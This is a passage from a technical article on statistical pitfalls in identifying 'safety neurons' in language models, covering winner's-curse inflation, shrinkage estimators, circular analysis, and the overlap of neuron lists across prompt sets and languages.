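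The running example has standard deviations of 1 between prompts and 0.3 between the neurons' true differences. With only 20 prompts a side, the standard error of each measured difference would be 0.32. A measured difference of 0.9 could then come from a neuron whose true difference is 0.9, or from one with a true difference of 0.5 and a sampling error of 0.4. True differences near 0.5 are about 22 times as common as those near 0.9, and a sampling error of 0.4 is not rare, so a true difference of 0.5 is about ten times as likely as one of 0.9.

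### The reliability ratio

The size of the inflation follows from a short calculation. Write a neuron's measured difference as

$$d=\delta+e$$

where δ is the true difference and e is the error from using a limited number of prompts. Across neurons, δ has variance $t^2$ (t is the spread of true differences here, not a t-statistic). With n prompts a side and a standard deviation of s from prompt to prompt, e has variance $2s^2/n$, the square of the standard error. The error is unrelated to the true difference, so the variance of d is $t^2+2s^2/n$ and the covariance of δ with d is just $t^2$. The best straight-line prediction of δ from d has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance:

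$$E[\delta\mid d]=\frac{t^2}{t^2+2s^2/n}\;d$$

If δ and e are both normally distributed around zero, this line gives the expected true difference exactly. The fraction is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in measured differences that comes from true differences. Multiplying every measured difference by this ratio pulls the estimates toward zero, which is the simplest form of shrinkage. If the true differences centre on another value, the estimates should shrink toward that value instead.

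The table applies the formula to the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest measured differences in the running example.

| Prompts per side | Reliability ratio | Average measured difference | Average true difference | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 111% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 44% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1% |

The smallest study reports the largest differences, even though the neurons it selects are the weakest. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, a common size for an identification set, the inflation is modest.

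These are averages, and individual neurons vary around them. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, a neuron with a measured difference of 0.90 has a 95 per cent chance of a true difference between about 0 and 0.85. With 200 of each, a neuron measured at 0.65 has the same chance of a true difference between 0.40 and 0.77.

A researcher can estimate $t^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured differences across all neurons. A reader can do the same for a published study only if it reports the scores of all neurons, since the selected ones alone do not show the full spread. Alternatively, the researcher can split the prompts in half, measure every neuron on each half, and correlate the two sets of differences. If that correlation is r, the reliability ratio for the full prompt set is 2r/(1 + r).

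The subtraction method overestimates the reliability ratio when prompts cluster. With 200 prompts of each kind and the design effect of 4.8 from the earlier example, the true ratio is 0.65. A researcher who treats the prompts as independent will mistake the extra noise for true variation between neurons and estimate 0.93. Splitting the data by whole categories instead of single prompts avoids most of this error. Neither shrinkage nor a larger sample removes differences caused by punctuation or length.

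### When one ratio does not suit every neuron

Correcting every difference by a single ratio assumes that true differences follow a normal distribution, in which very strong neurons hardly exist. Suppose the network again contains the 500 extra neurons with a true difference of 2.0. With 20 prompts a side, the formula would cut a measured difference of 2.0 to about 1.0. But almost no ordinary neuron would reach 2.0 by luck, so a neuron with that measurement is very probably one of the 500, and its expected true difference is 1.99. A milder form of the same problem arises whenever the distribution has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution.

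Tweedie's formula replaces the fixed ratio with a correction that depends on how many neurons have similar scores:

$$E[\delta\mid d]=d+SE^2\,\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}d}\log f(d)$$

Here f is the density of measured differences across all neurons, which the researcher can estimate by fitting a smooth curve to their histogram. The correction is large where the histogram falls steeply, because most neurons measured at d there have true differences below d. It is close to zero where the histogram is flat or has a bump, as it would near 2.0 in the example. If f is normal, the formula gives the same correction as the reliability ratio. The formula still assumes normal measurement error, but not normal true differences.

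Herbert Robbins first published Tweedie's formula in 1956, and Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines how well it corrects the winner's curse. The formula can give a very different result from shrinking every difference by a single ratio. In a well-known prostate cancer dataset, the largest z-score among 6,033 genes is 5.29. A single ratio would shrink it to about 1.2, while Tweedie's formula gives 4.0. The formula is weakest in the far tail, where the selected neurons lie, because few neurons there determine the slope of the curve.

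*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) introduced adaptive shrinkage, which makes the tail easier to estimate by assuming that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero. The method represents that distribution as a mixture of normal curves of many widths, plus a spike for effects of exactly zero, and finds the mixture that best fits the data. It then calculates a range of plausible true values for each unit. If the model's assumptions hold, these ranges remain valid for any subset that a researcher picks after seeing the data. In Stephens's simulations, most of the nominal 95 per cent bounds held between 92 and 96 per cent of the time. The software takes about 20 seconds to process 100,000 effects on a laptop, so it would take little more than a minute for Llama-2-7B's neurons.

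A single peak at zero is a reasonable assumption if many neurons differ slightly and few differ a lot. It is wrong if safety neurons form a separate group, as some papers suggest. When Stephens simulated effects with two separate peaks, the method slightly understated error rates. Correlated measurements are a bigger concern because the method treats the units as independent. Stephens points out that most alternatives do too.

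If every neuron has the same standard error, shrinkage does not change their ranking. The reliability ratio multiplies all the differences by the same number, and Tweedie's formula also preserves their order when f is known exactly. Top-k selection therefore returns the same neurons, and shrinkage corrects only the estimates of how strongly they respond.

When some neurons are measured with more noise than others, shrinking their differences can change their order. In the table of five invented neurons near the start, A has a measured difference of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.30, while B has 0.40 and 0.04. With t = 0.3, the reliability ratios are 0.50 and 0.98, so A shrinks to 0.30 and B to 0.39, which puts B ahead. Clustering can have the same effect. With 200 prompts a side, a neuron measured at 0.70 with a design effect of 4.8 shrinks to 0.46, while one measured at 0.60 without clustering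 shrinks only to 0.54 and ranks higher.

Stephens warns that this reordering depends on the true effects being unrelated to their standard errors. Raw activations break that condition, since multiplying a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies its true difference and standard error by ten. If effects grow in proportion to standard errors, the adaptive method gives units exactly the same ranking as their p-values. Dividing each neuron's difference by its standard deviation before shrinking removes most of the problem.

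The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and with few prompts some neurons will get a high t-statistic only because their activations happened to vary little. Gordon Smyth's moderated t-statistic, introduced in 2004 for gene-activity data, shrinks the variances instead of the differences:

$$\tilde s_j^2=\frac{d_0 s_0^2+d_j s_j^2}{d_0+d_j}$$

The variance $s_j^2$ comes from neuron j's own data and has $d_j$ degrees of freedom, roughly the number of prompts. The typical variance $s_0^2$ and its weight $d_0$ are estimated from all neurons together. If $d_0$ were 10, the typical variance would get more than half the weight with five harmful and five harmless prompts, but only 2.5 per cent with 200 of each. Moderation is therefore useful for very small prompt sets but makes little difference for most published ones. It also does not correct the inflated differences.

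### Measuring the selected neurons again

A simpler remedy is to measure the selected neurons on the confirmation set and report those differences. The chance variation in the identification prompts that helped a neuron get selected does not carry over to new prompts, so the new average is an unbiased estimate whatever the distribution of true differences. The prompts have to be new because running the old ones through the same model again reproduces the same activations, including the chance variation.

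Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for selection. In the running example, using all 200 prompts a side to pick the top 5 per cent gives neurons with an average true difference of 0.59. Selecting with 100 and saving 100 for confirmation lowers that only slightly, to 0.56. With only 20 a side in total, splitting lowers it from 0.43 to 0.34. Estimates for single neurons are also less precise, with a margin of about ±0.28 from 100 confirmation prompts a side, compared with ±0.19 for shrinkage using all 200. Shrinkage makes better use of scarce prompts, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on its assumptions.

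The confirmation set no longer gives an unbiased estimate once it has been used to select neurons. Suppose the researcher measures the neurons on the 100 saved prompts, keeps the better half, and reports their average on those same prompts. That average will be about 0.73, but the true figure is about 0.66, because the second selection reintroduces the winner's curse.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) checked their selected units on held-out data. They searched 20 language models for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. Their method resembles the search for safety neurons and comes from neuroscience, where researchers use a set of contrasting stimuli, called a localizer, to find the brain regions involved in a task. They gave the models stories that require theory of mind and control stories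 that do not, and used a t-test to compare each unit's activity on the two sets. If more than 1 per cent of units were significant, they kept the top 1 per cent.

For the check, the team divided the stories into ten parts. It selected units on nine, tested whether those units still differed on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The difference was significant in at least nine of the ten rounds for three localizers, and in at least eight for two more. For two stricter localizers, which required a unit to differ in every pairing of target and control sets, the difference was significant in only five to seven rounds. A coding error kept an eighth localizer out of the results.

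This check avoids the winner's curse, and few studies of selected units include one. But any two rounds share 89 per cent of the stories they use for selection, so nine successes in ten rounds are much weaker evidence than nine in ten separate studies. The held-out parts are small, which may explain some of the failures. The significance test also doesn't measure how much of the original difference remained. Reporting the average difference on both the selection and test parts would have shown this without further experiments.

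### Double dipping in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about this problem in 2009. A scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers often picked the voxels that showed an effect and then used the same scans to report how strong it was. Critics call this double dipping or circular analysis.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, became suspicious because published correlations between brain activity and personality were too high to be plausible. Measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

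$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

With reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for brain scans, even a perfect true correlation should be measured as only about 0.74. Many papers reported higher correlations. The team asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles. For 28 of those, they had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

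Vul and colleagues demonstrated this effect by simulating experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. Averaging the voxels that passed p < 0.01 produced very high correlations. The researchers also searched 3,315 stocks and found a set whose prices over ten days had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this inflation, because it sets the threshold for selection and leaves the reported differences unchanged. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed mainly the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. In the running example with 20 prompts a side, a neuron needs a measured difference of about 1.7 to pass Bonferroni, and one that just passes has an expected true difference of only 0.8. A strict threshold keeps chance findings off the list, but in a small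 study it also ensures that every difference on the list looks very large.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues give another demonstration, this time with classifiers, which safety-neuron studies also use. They scanned people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was alive or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a simple classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the team kept the test scans out of the voxel selection, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. For the kind of object it fell to about 75 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent expected by chance.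 The original analysis could not distinguish the object result, which was real but inflated, from the task result, which was an artefact.

Splitting the data into training and test sets therefore does not protect against inflated results if both sets were used to select the neurons. A monitor that reads 1,500 safety neurons needs to be tested on prompts that were used neither to choose the neurons nor to train the classifier.

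Selection can also bias a comparison that looks unrelated to it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B. Similarly, neurons selected by comparing AdvBench with Alpaca will seem to respond more to AdvBench than to HarmBench if the researcher reuses the AdvBench measurements.

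A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers group brain cells by their baseline activity, which makes the cells that started low seem to become more active. If someone selects safety neurons with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts and measures them on new prompts after fine-tuning, the neurons' average difference will fall from 0.90 to 0.43 even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

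Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, but noted that a paper's main claim might not depend on it and that many of the distortions could be small. They said the practice had spread because circularity is "the error that beautifies results", and more attractive results make a paper easier to publish.

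### Choosing k, the layer or the strength by the best result

Researchers who intervene on a model also choose how many neurons to change, in which layers, and how strongly. If they try many settings and report the best, they are again selecting the highest of many noisy numbers. Suppose that changing neurons in any one of 32 layers makes a model refuse 70 per cent of harmful prompts, and that each layer is tested on 100 prompts. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to reach nearly 80 per cent, even though all the layers are equally good. Trying five neuron counts and four strengths in each layer makes 640 settings, and the best would then appear to reach about 84 per cent.

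Because a prompt that is easy to refuse raises the results for every setting, testing all the settings on the same prompts reduces the inflation, but does not remove it. The usual solution is to split the prompts into three sets. Researchers use the first to rank the neurons, the second to choose k, the layer and the strength, and the third, the confirmation set, to measure the chosen combination once. If there are too few prompts for that, they can publish the results for every setting, so readers can see whether the best one stands out or is only the highest of many similar, noisy results.

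### How much of a failed replication is the winner's curse

Geneticists have measured how much inflated first estimates contribute to poor replication. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 332 genome-wide studies of measurable traits that had tried to replicate their findings. Only 100 reported enough information to check. In those 100, researchers had tested associations at 1,652 separate places in the genome in a second sample, and 793 (48 per cent) replicated at p < 0.05.

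Palmer and Pe'er calculated from the effect sizes in the first samples that 1,498 associations should have replicated. They then corrected each effect for the inflation caused by selecting only those that passed a significance threshold. Effects just above the threshold shrank most, because they were the most likely to have needed luck to pass it. The correction lowered the prediction to 888, so the winner's curse accounted for about 87 per cent of the shortfall in replications.

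Two other problems explained the rest. Some studies had looked for replication in people of a different continental ancestry, and many had overstated the size of the second sample by ignoring missing data. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457. The match is close, but the team selected those 39 papers by removing ones that fitted poorly for known reasons. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, also found that the winner's curse alone often doesn't explain replication rates and that differences between studies have to be modelled as well.

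*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares several of these corrections that need only published summary results. The threshold-based ones could help in judging a safety-neuron paper that reports differences and standard errors only for the selected neurons.

The same calculation predicts how many of the selected neurons should pass a test on a confirmation set. In the running example with 20 prompts a side, only 31 per cent of the top neurons would reach p < 0.05 in the same direction on 20 new prompts a side, even if the new prompts came from exactly the same sources. Someone who took the measured differences at face value would expect 78 per cent. With 200 effectively independent prompts a side, nearly all the top neurons should pass. If many fail at that size, the neurons most likely respond to something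 that differs between the selection and confirmation sets, since the winner's curse would not explain the failures.

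## Measuring whether new prompts select the same neurons

A confirmation set shows whether the selected neurons still respond differently to harmful prompts when the prompts are new. A developer who plans to freeze a particular list also needs to know whether selecting with those new prompts would have produced the same neurons, which a confirmation set does not show. The direct test is to repeat the whole selection on new prompts and compare the lists, but the overlap figures are easy to misread.

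### Overlap between two lists and among ten

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union or IoU. For two sets A and B,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard overlap, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two sets have the same size and share a fraction s of their members, then J = s/(2 − s), so two lists of equal size with 80 per cent of their neurons in common have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. Some papers report s and others report J, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

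Two lists also overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain 5 per cent of all neurons will share 0.25 per cent of them, and their union will cover 9.75 per cent, which gives an overlap of about 0.026. Two random halves of the network would reach 0.33. Ludmila Kuncheva proposed a correction in 2007. For two sets of k units out of n, with r units in common, her index is

$$K=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}$$

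The term k²/n is the number of units that two random sets would share on average. The index is therefore about 0 for random sets and 1 for identical ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown extended it in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018) to any number of sets, which may differ in size:

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_j \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_j(1-p_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}$$

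Here M is the number of sets, $p_j$ is the share of sets that contain unit j, and $\bar k$ is the average set size. The numerator is small when most units are in nearly all the sets or almost none. If all the sets have the same size, the result equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of sets.

Some studies report a many-way overlap, which is the number of units found in every set divided by the number found in at least one. This is a much stricter measure than the overlap between two sets. Suppose ten sets of 100 neurons share a core of 80, and the other 20 neurons in each set appear in no other set. Any two sets have an overlap of 80/120 = 0.67, but the ten-way overlap is 80/(80 + 200) = 0.29. Adding another set can never raise the many-way overlap, because it can only remove neurons from the numerator and add them to the denominator. The overlap expected by chance is negligible,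 at less than one in a trillion for ten random sets that each contain 5 per cent of the neurons.

In the running example, a researcher selects the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest measured differences. If someone repeats the study with the same number of new prompts from the same sources, the correlation between the two sets of measured differences equals the reliability ratio. The expected overlap between the two selections of neurons can be calculated from this correlation.

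| Prompts per side | Share of the list selected again | Kuncheva's index | Pairwise Jaccard | Ten-way Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 0.19 | 0.13 | about 0.001 |
| 200 | 64% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 88% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

In the 200-prompt row, the ten-way overlap is only 0.12, even though the prompts are independent, the sources have not changed, and the measured differences in two samples correlate at 0.9.

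The share of neurons selected again falls from 64 to about 35 per cent when the prompts are clustered, with the design effect of 4.8 from the earlier example, and the new prompts cover new categories of harm.

### Why neurons near the cut-off come and go

Most of the turnover comes from neurons close to the cut-off. With 200 prompts of each kind, a neuron that only just makes the top 5 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of being selected again with new prompts. A neuron that only just makes the top 1 per cent has an 85 per cent chance of returning to the top 5 per cent, and one that only just makes the top 0.1 per cent has a chance above 99 per cent.

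The cut-off, a difference of 0.52, is an arbitrary point in a smooth distribution. About 14,000 of Llama-2-7B's neurons would have a true difference within 0.1 below it, and about 8,000 within 0.1 above it. Sampling error is also about 0.1, so many of these neurons are selected in one study but not in another. Two studies can therefore produce quite different lists even though they measured nearly the same thing.

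Varying k helps distinguish this situation from one with a real group of safety neurons. In the running example, stricter selection is less repeatable, and two lists of the top 1 per cent share about 54 per cent of their neurons. If the network also contained the 500 neurons with a true difference of 2.0, two lists of the top 500 would be almost identical, and the overlap would drop as k grew beyond 500. A plot of overlap against k would show this drop, which cannot be seen from the overlap at a single k.

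Cancer researchers had the same problem in the 2000s. Two well-known lists of genes for predicting breast cancer outcomes, one of 70 genes and one of 76, had only three genes in common. Different patients and laboratory methods could have explained this, so Ein-Dor and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, applied one method to one dataset and varied only which patients they used to select the genes. The lists still changed greatly, and many of them predicted the outcome equally well. They changed because many genes had similar correlations with survival, and those correlations fluctuated from one group of patients to another. In a second paper (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that a study would need several thousand patients for two lists to typically share half of their genes.

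Lists of breast cancer genes looked more meaningful than they were because they predicted outcomes well. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes of the same size, and 28 of the 47 did not predict outcome significantly better than the random sets. The activity of many genes tracks how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so almost any large set of genes contains that information. A monitor built on safety neurons could likewise work well because many neurons carry the same information, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the particular neurons on the list matter more than others.

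### Four methods tested on ten prompt sets

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether different harmful prompts lead to the same safety region. They tried each of four published methods on ten identification sets: the set from the original paper and nine samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. None of the four methods ranks units by the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the results do not directly apply to that procedure.

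Boyi Wei and colleagues' 2024 method scores single weights and has two versions, both using 128 examples per identification set. SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the model's loss on refusal answers, and Wanda estimates how much it affects a layer's output. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 method used 200 queries per set and keeps units that matter for every query. NLSR used 2,000 examples per set and works on LoRA weights, which are small matrices that developers train and add to a model instead of changing the model's original weights. The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects whole layers.

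Li and colleagues also removed "utility" units from each safety set. They ran the same method on a version of the Alpaca instructions without safety-related examples and dropped every unit it selected there.

| Method | Ten-way overlap | Ten-way overlap without utility units |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, SNIP version | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wei and colleagues, Wanda version | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
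| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. Overlap was higher with looser cut-offs, as in the running example. On Llama-2-7B, SNIP's overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1 per cent of weights to 0.42 for the top 9 per cent.

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset. They say that a fully consistent method would score exactly 1, but no selection from a limited sample could meet that standard. The figures before utility removal indicate more agreement than they appear to. Ten sets would produce SNIP's 0.29 if 80 per cent of each set were common to all ten and the rest were unique to that set. For sets of equal size, a ten-way overlap of 0.62 requires two sets to share, on average, at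 least 87 per cent of their units. Even an overlap of 0.16 requires them to share about half.

NLSR's overlap of 0.01 on Mistral-7B is low by any standard, but the change in prompts may not be the only reason. The method trains new LoRA weights on each identification set, so its results also vary with the training. Entry-by-entry overlap is also a poor measure of agreement here, because two sets of LoRA weights can have exactly the same effect on a model while their individual entries differ.

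The drop in overlap depended on which set the team added last. For Zhao and colleagues' method on Llama-3-8B, without utility units, the overlap fell by only 3.3 per cent when the last set was one of the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, compared with 23.7 per cent when it was the original paper's set. The nine samples are almost identical in meaning, by a standard measure of text similarity, while the original set differs slightly. In pairwise comparisons, the original set's overlap with each of the nine was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any two of the nine.

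Prompts from a different source therefore select different units, but this explains only part of the instability. The final overlap across all ten sets was 0.19, so the nine similar samples must have had an overlap of about 0.25 before the original set was added. Those nine differ only in which prompts happened to be drawn from one collection. Most of the shortfall from a perfect overlap of 1 therefore arose without any change of source, which suggests noise near the cut-off more than dataset-specific patterns. Li and colleagues mention a related possibility, that a safety region may exist without a precise boundary.

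### What removing the utility units reveals

The fall in overlap after utility removal undermines the idea of safety neurons more than the original overlap does. With Zhao and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B, overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose each set of 100 units consists of a common core and some units of its own. An overlap of 0.62 then means a core of 94 units, and the utility prompts must have selected at least 83 of them for the overlap to fall to 0.16. On this simplified picture, most of the units that harmful prompts consistently select also matter for ordinary prompts, and the units specific to safety are the ones that change from one set to another.

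In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in attention layers. They scored units by how much the model's output changed without them, took the top 3 per cent for harmful prompts and the top 3 per cent for ordinary ones, and kept those only on the harmful list. Across three models and seven languages, 91 to 95 per cent of the units on the ordinary list were also on the harmful list. They take this as confirmation that subtracting the ordinary list removes units with general language functions.

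It also means that the safety neurons are the 5 to 9 per cent of a list left after the subtraction, and many of them may be units just above the cut-off on one list and just below it on the other. In the running example, two samples of 2,000 prompts a side from the same sources disagree on 12 per cent of their lists. The two cases use different scores, so the comparison is rough, but noise alone could produce a remainder of this size. The team's tests of the model's behaviour suggest that the remaining units are not all noise. Repeating the subtraction on new prompts would show how many of them are selected again.

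Subtraction is still useful for removing general-purpose units, but it adds noise because it combines the errors of two lists. A researcher can reduce this noise by requiring a clear gap between a unit's scores on the two kinds of prompt, rather than only requiring the scores to fall on opposite sides of one cut-off.

### Single kinds of harm and the layer method

Li and colleagues also built identification sets that each covered one kind of harm. They used five of these with SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve with Zhao and colleagues' method. Overlap varied much more from pair to pair than it had with the earlier sets. With SNIP and Wanda, sets with more similar prompts tended to select more similar weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28 with Zhao and colleagues' method.

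The stronger correlations are based on ten pairs of sets, and some had p-values above 0.1. The pairs are not independent, since each set belongs to four of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Still, someone who selects weights with SNIP using only cybercrime prompts should not expect to find the same weights that matter for violence.

The layer method, SafeLayer (Shen Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a mixed result. The first of its two stages compares the model's internal response to pairs of ordinary prompts with its response to pairs of one ordinary and one harmful prompt, and finds where in the network the two begin to diverge. This pattern was much the same with all ten harmful sets.

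The second stage is supposed to find the exact boundaries. It scales the weights in a range of layers up or down and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming prompts the model refuses. The original code for recognizing refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried both keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater, but could not reproduce the published results with either. When they used two other prompt sets from OR-Bench, refusals peaked at different layers. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the upper boundary was layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the prompt set. Harmful and ordinary prompts do seem to begin to diverge in the middle layers.

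### Lists selected by differences in activity

A study of grammar gives closer evidence on methods that compare a unit's average activity under two conditions. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They recorded activations at the last token, compared their sizes with a Welch t-test, and kept the top 1 per cent of units. This is close to the basic procedure for safety neurons, except that it ranks units by the t-statistic and ignores the sign of the activation.

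The team split each set of pairs in half and selected units separately on each half. Averaged over seven models, the two lists shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon (a Jaccard overlap of 0.46 to 0.91). Two random lists would share 1 per cent. The team also repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The lists then shared 1.03 per cent, so neither the selection rule nor a few units with unusually large activations can explain the result.

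Ranking units by a contrast in activity can therefore be quite repeatable with 500 well-matched pairs. These conditions are easier than those of most safety studies, since the sentences came from automatic templates, both halves used the same templates, and a grammatical error is much more uniform than harmfulness. Harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca could also produce very repeatable lists, because the two sets would consistently differ in punctuation and length.

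Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how repeatable a list of units was and how much switching those units off hurt the model's grammar, so repeatability does not establish that the units cause the behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, which are small networks of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. They tested three small language models on three simple tasks, including choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, searched for a circuit again with each sample, and compared the results. The average pairwise Jaccard overlap was 0.56, so two circuits typically shared about 70 per cent of their connections.

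They traced part of the instability to the individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the smallest model, they measured each connection's effect exactly instead of using the usual faster approximations. The effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a common approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

Choices of method affected the overlap even more than the prompts did. In one model, two versions of the search found circuits with a Jaccard overlap of just 0.09. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, but they shared only three connections. In sets this small, changing a single connection shifts the overlap sharply, so the 0.56 can't be used to predict the overlap between lists of thousands of neurons.

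New datasets from the same generator produced an overlap of 0.79, which is puzzling because the bootstrap samples produced a lower one. Bootstrap samples come from one dataset, so lists based on them would normally agree at least as well as lists based on new datasets.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the mean pairwise overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples. For lists of equal size, this means sharing 89 per cent of the units. The running example falls just short of this threshold even with 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. The threshold is reasonable for a claim that a particular list is *the* set of safety neurons, but a list's highest-ranked units can be very stable even if the whole list doesn't meet it.

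### Do languages share safety neurons?

Researchers disagree about whether a model uses the same neurons to handle harmful requests in different languages. Zhao and colleagues (2025) selected safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Two languages typically shared less than 30 per cent of these neurons. They concluded that safety capabilities do not transfer between languages, which would explain why a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Thai.

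Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize the safety neurons that languages share. They count a language's safety neuron as shared if it is also on the English list, and they report that models are safer in languages with more shared neurons. They propose that English safety neurons act as a bridge to other languages, though the shared neurons differ from one language to another.

These findings are compatible. An overlap of 30 per cent is far above chance for sets that contain less than 1 per cent of a model, and it means that many neurons are shared. But to interpret an overlap across languages, we need to know how much two sets of prompts in one language would share. Li and colleagues' experiments provide that baseline for the 2025 method. In the same three models, the ten-way overlap was 0.57 to 0.62, which implies that two mostly English prompt sets share at least 84 per cent of their units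 on average. The drop to 30 per cent is therefore much too large to be sampling noise, and language does affect which units this method selects.

*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher overlap using a different score, which is close to the basic mean difference. The score adds the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts to the effect size, after standardizing each within each block of the network. The paper selects the 5,000 highest-scoring units in each of six languages. The units common to all six make up about 21 per cent of each language's list in Qwen3-8B and 27 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

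Those figures are six-way intersections, so they understate how much two languages share. Xie and colleagues also report that the union of the six lists contains 1.35 per cent of the units in Qwen3-8B and 0.92 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The six-way Jaccard overlap is therefore about 0.09 in Qwen3-8B and 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B. These sizes imply that two languages share, on average, at least 40 per cent of their lists in Qwen3-8B and nearly 60 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

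Overlap also depends on which languages are compared. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that French, Spanish and German share about 55 to 60 per cent of their safety neurons in one model that handles images and text, while Chinese shares 30 to 40 per cent with Indo-European languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that languages with more similar grammar also shared more of the units selected for grammar. For subject–verb agreement, the overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72 per cent between Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

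Xie and colleagues use parallel prompts, which have the same content in every language, and Zhang and colleagues translate theirs, arguing that this varies only the language. But any accidental difference in topic between the harmful and harmless prompts then appears in every language, and neurons that respond to it will look like shared safety neurons. Running two different sets of prompts in each language would separate the effect of language from the effect of content.

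### Selection frequencies instead of a single list

A list hides the difference between a neuron that every sample selects and one that was lucky once. The simplest remedy is to report how often each neuron is selected:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the prompts, keeping matched pairs and whole categories together.
2. Repeat the entire selection on it, including any filters and the choice of cut-off.
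3. Do this at least 100 times.
4. Publish the share of samples in which each neuron was selected.

The researcher can measure this without running the model again, because the activations are already recorded. If the running example's 200-prompt study were repeated many times with new prompts, about 5,400 neurons would rank in the top 5 per cent in more than 90 per cent of the repeats, and another 28,000 would do so in between 10 and 90 per cent. Each study's top 5 per cent contains about 17,600 neurons, so it would include most of those 5,400 neurons and a selection of the others that changes from study to study.

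The right threshold for how often a neuron must be selected depends on the use. A developer who freezes neurons to protect refusals might include every neuron selected in at least a third of the samples, while someone who holds neurons at fixed values as the model runs would want only those selected most consistently.

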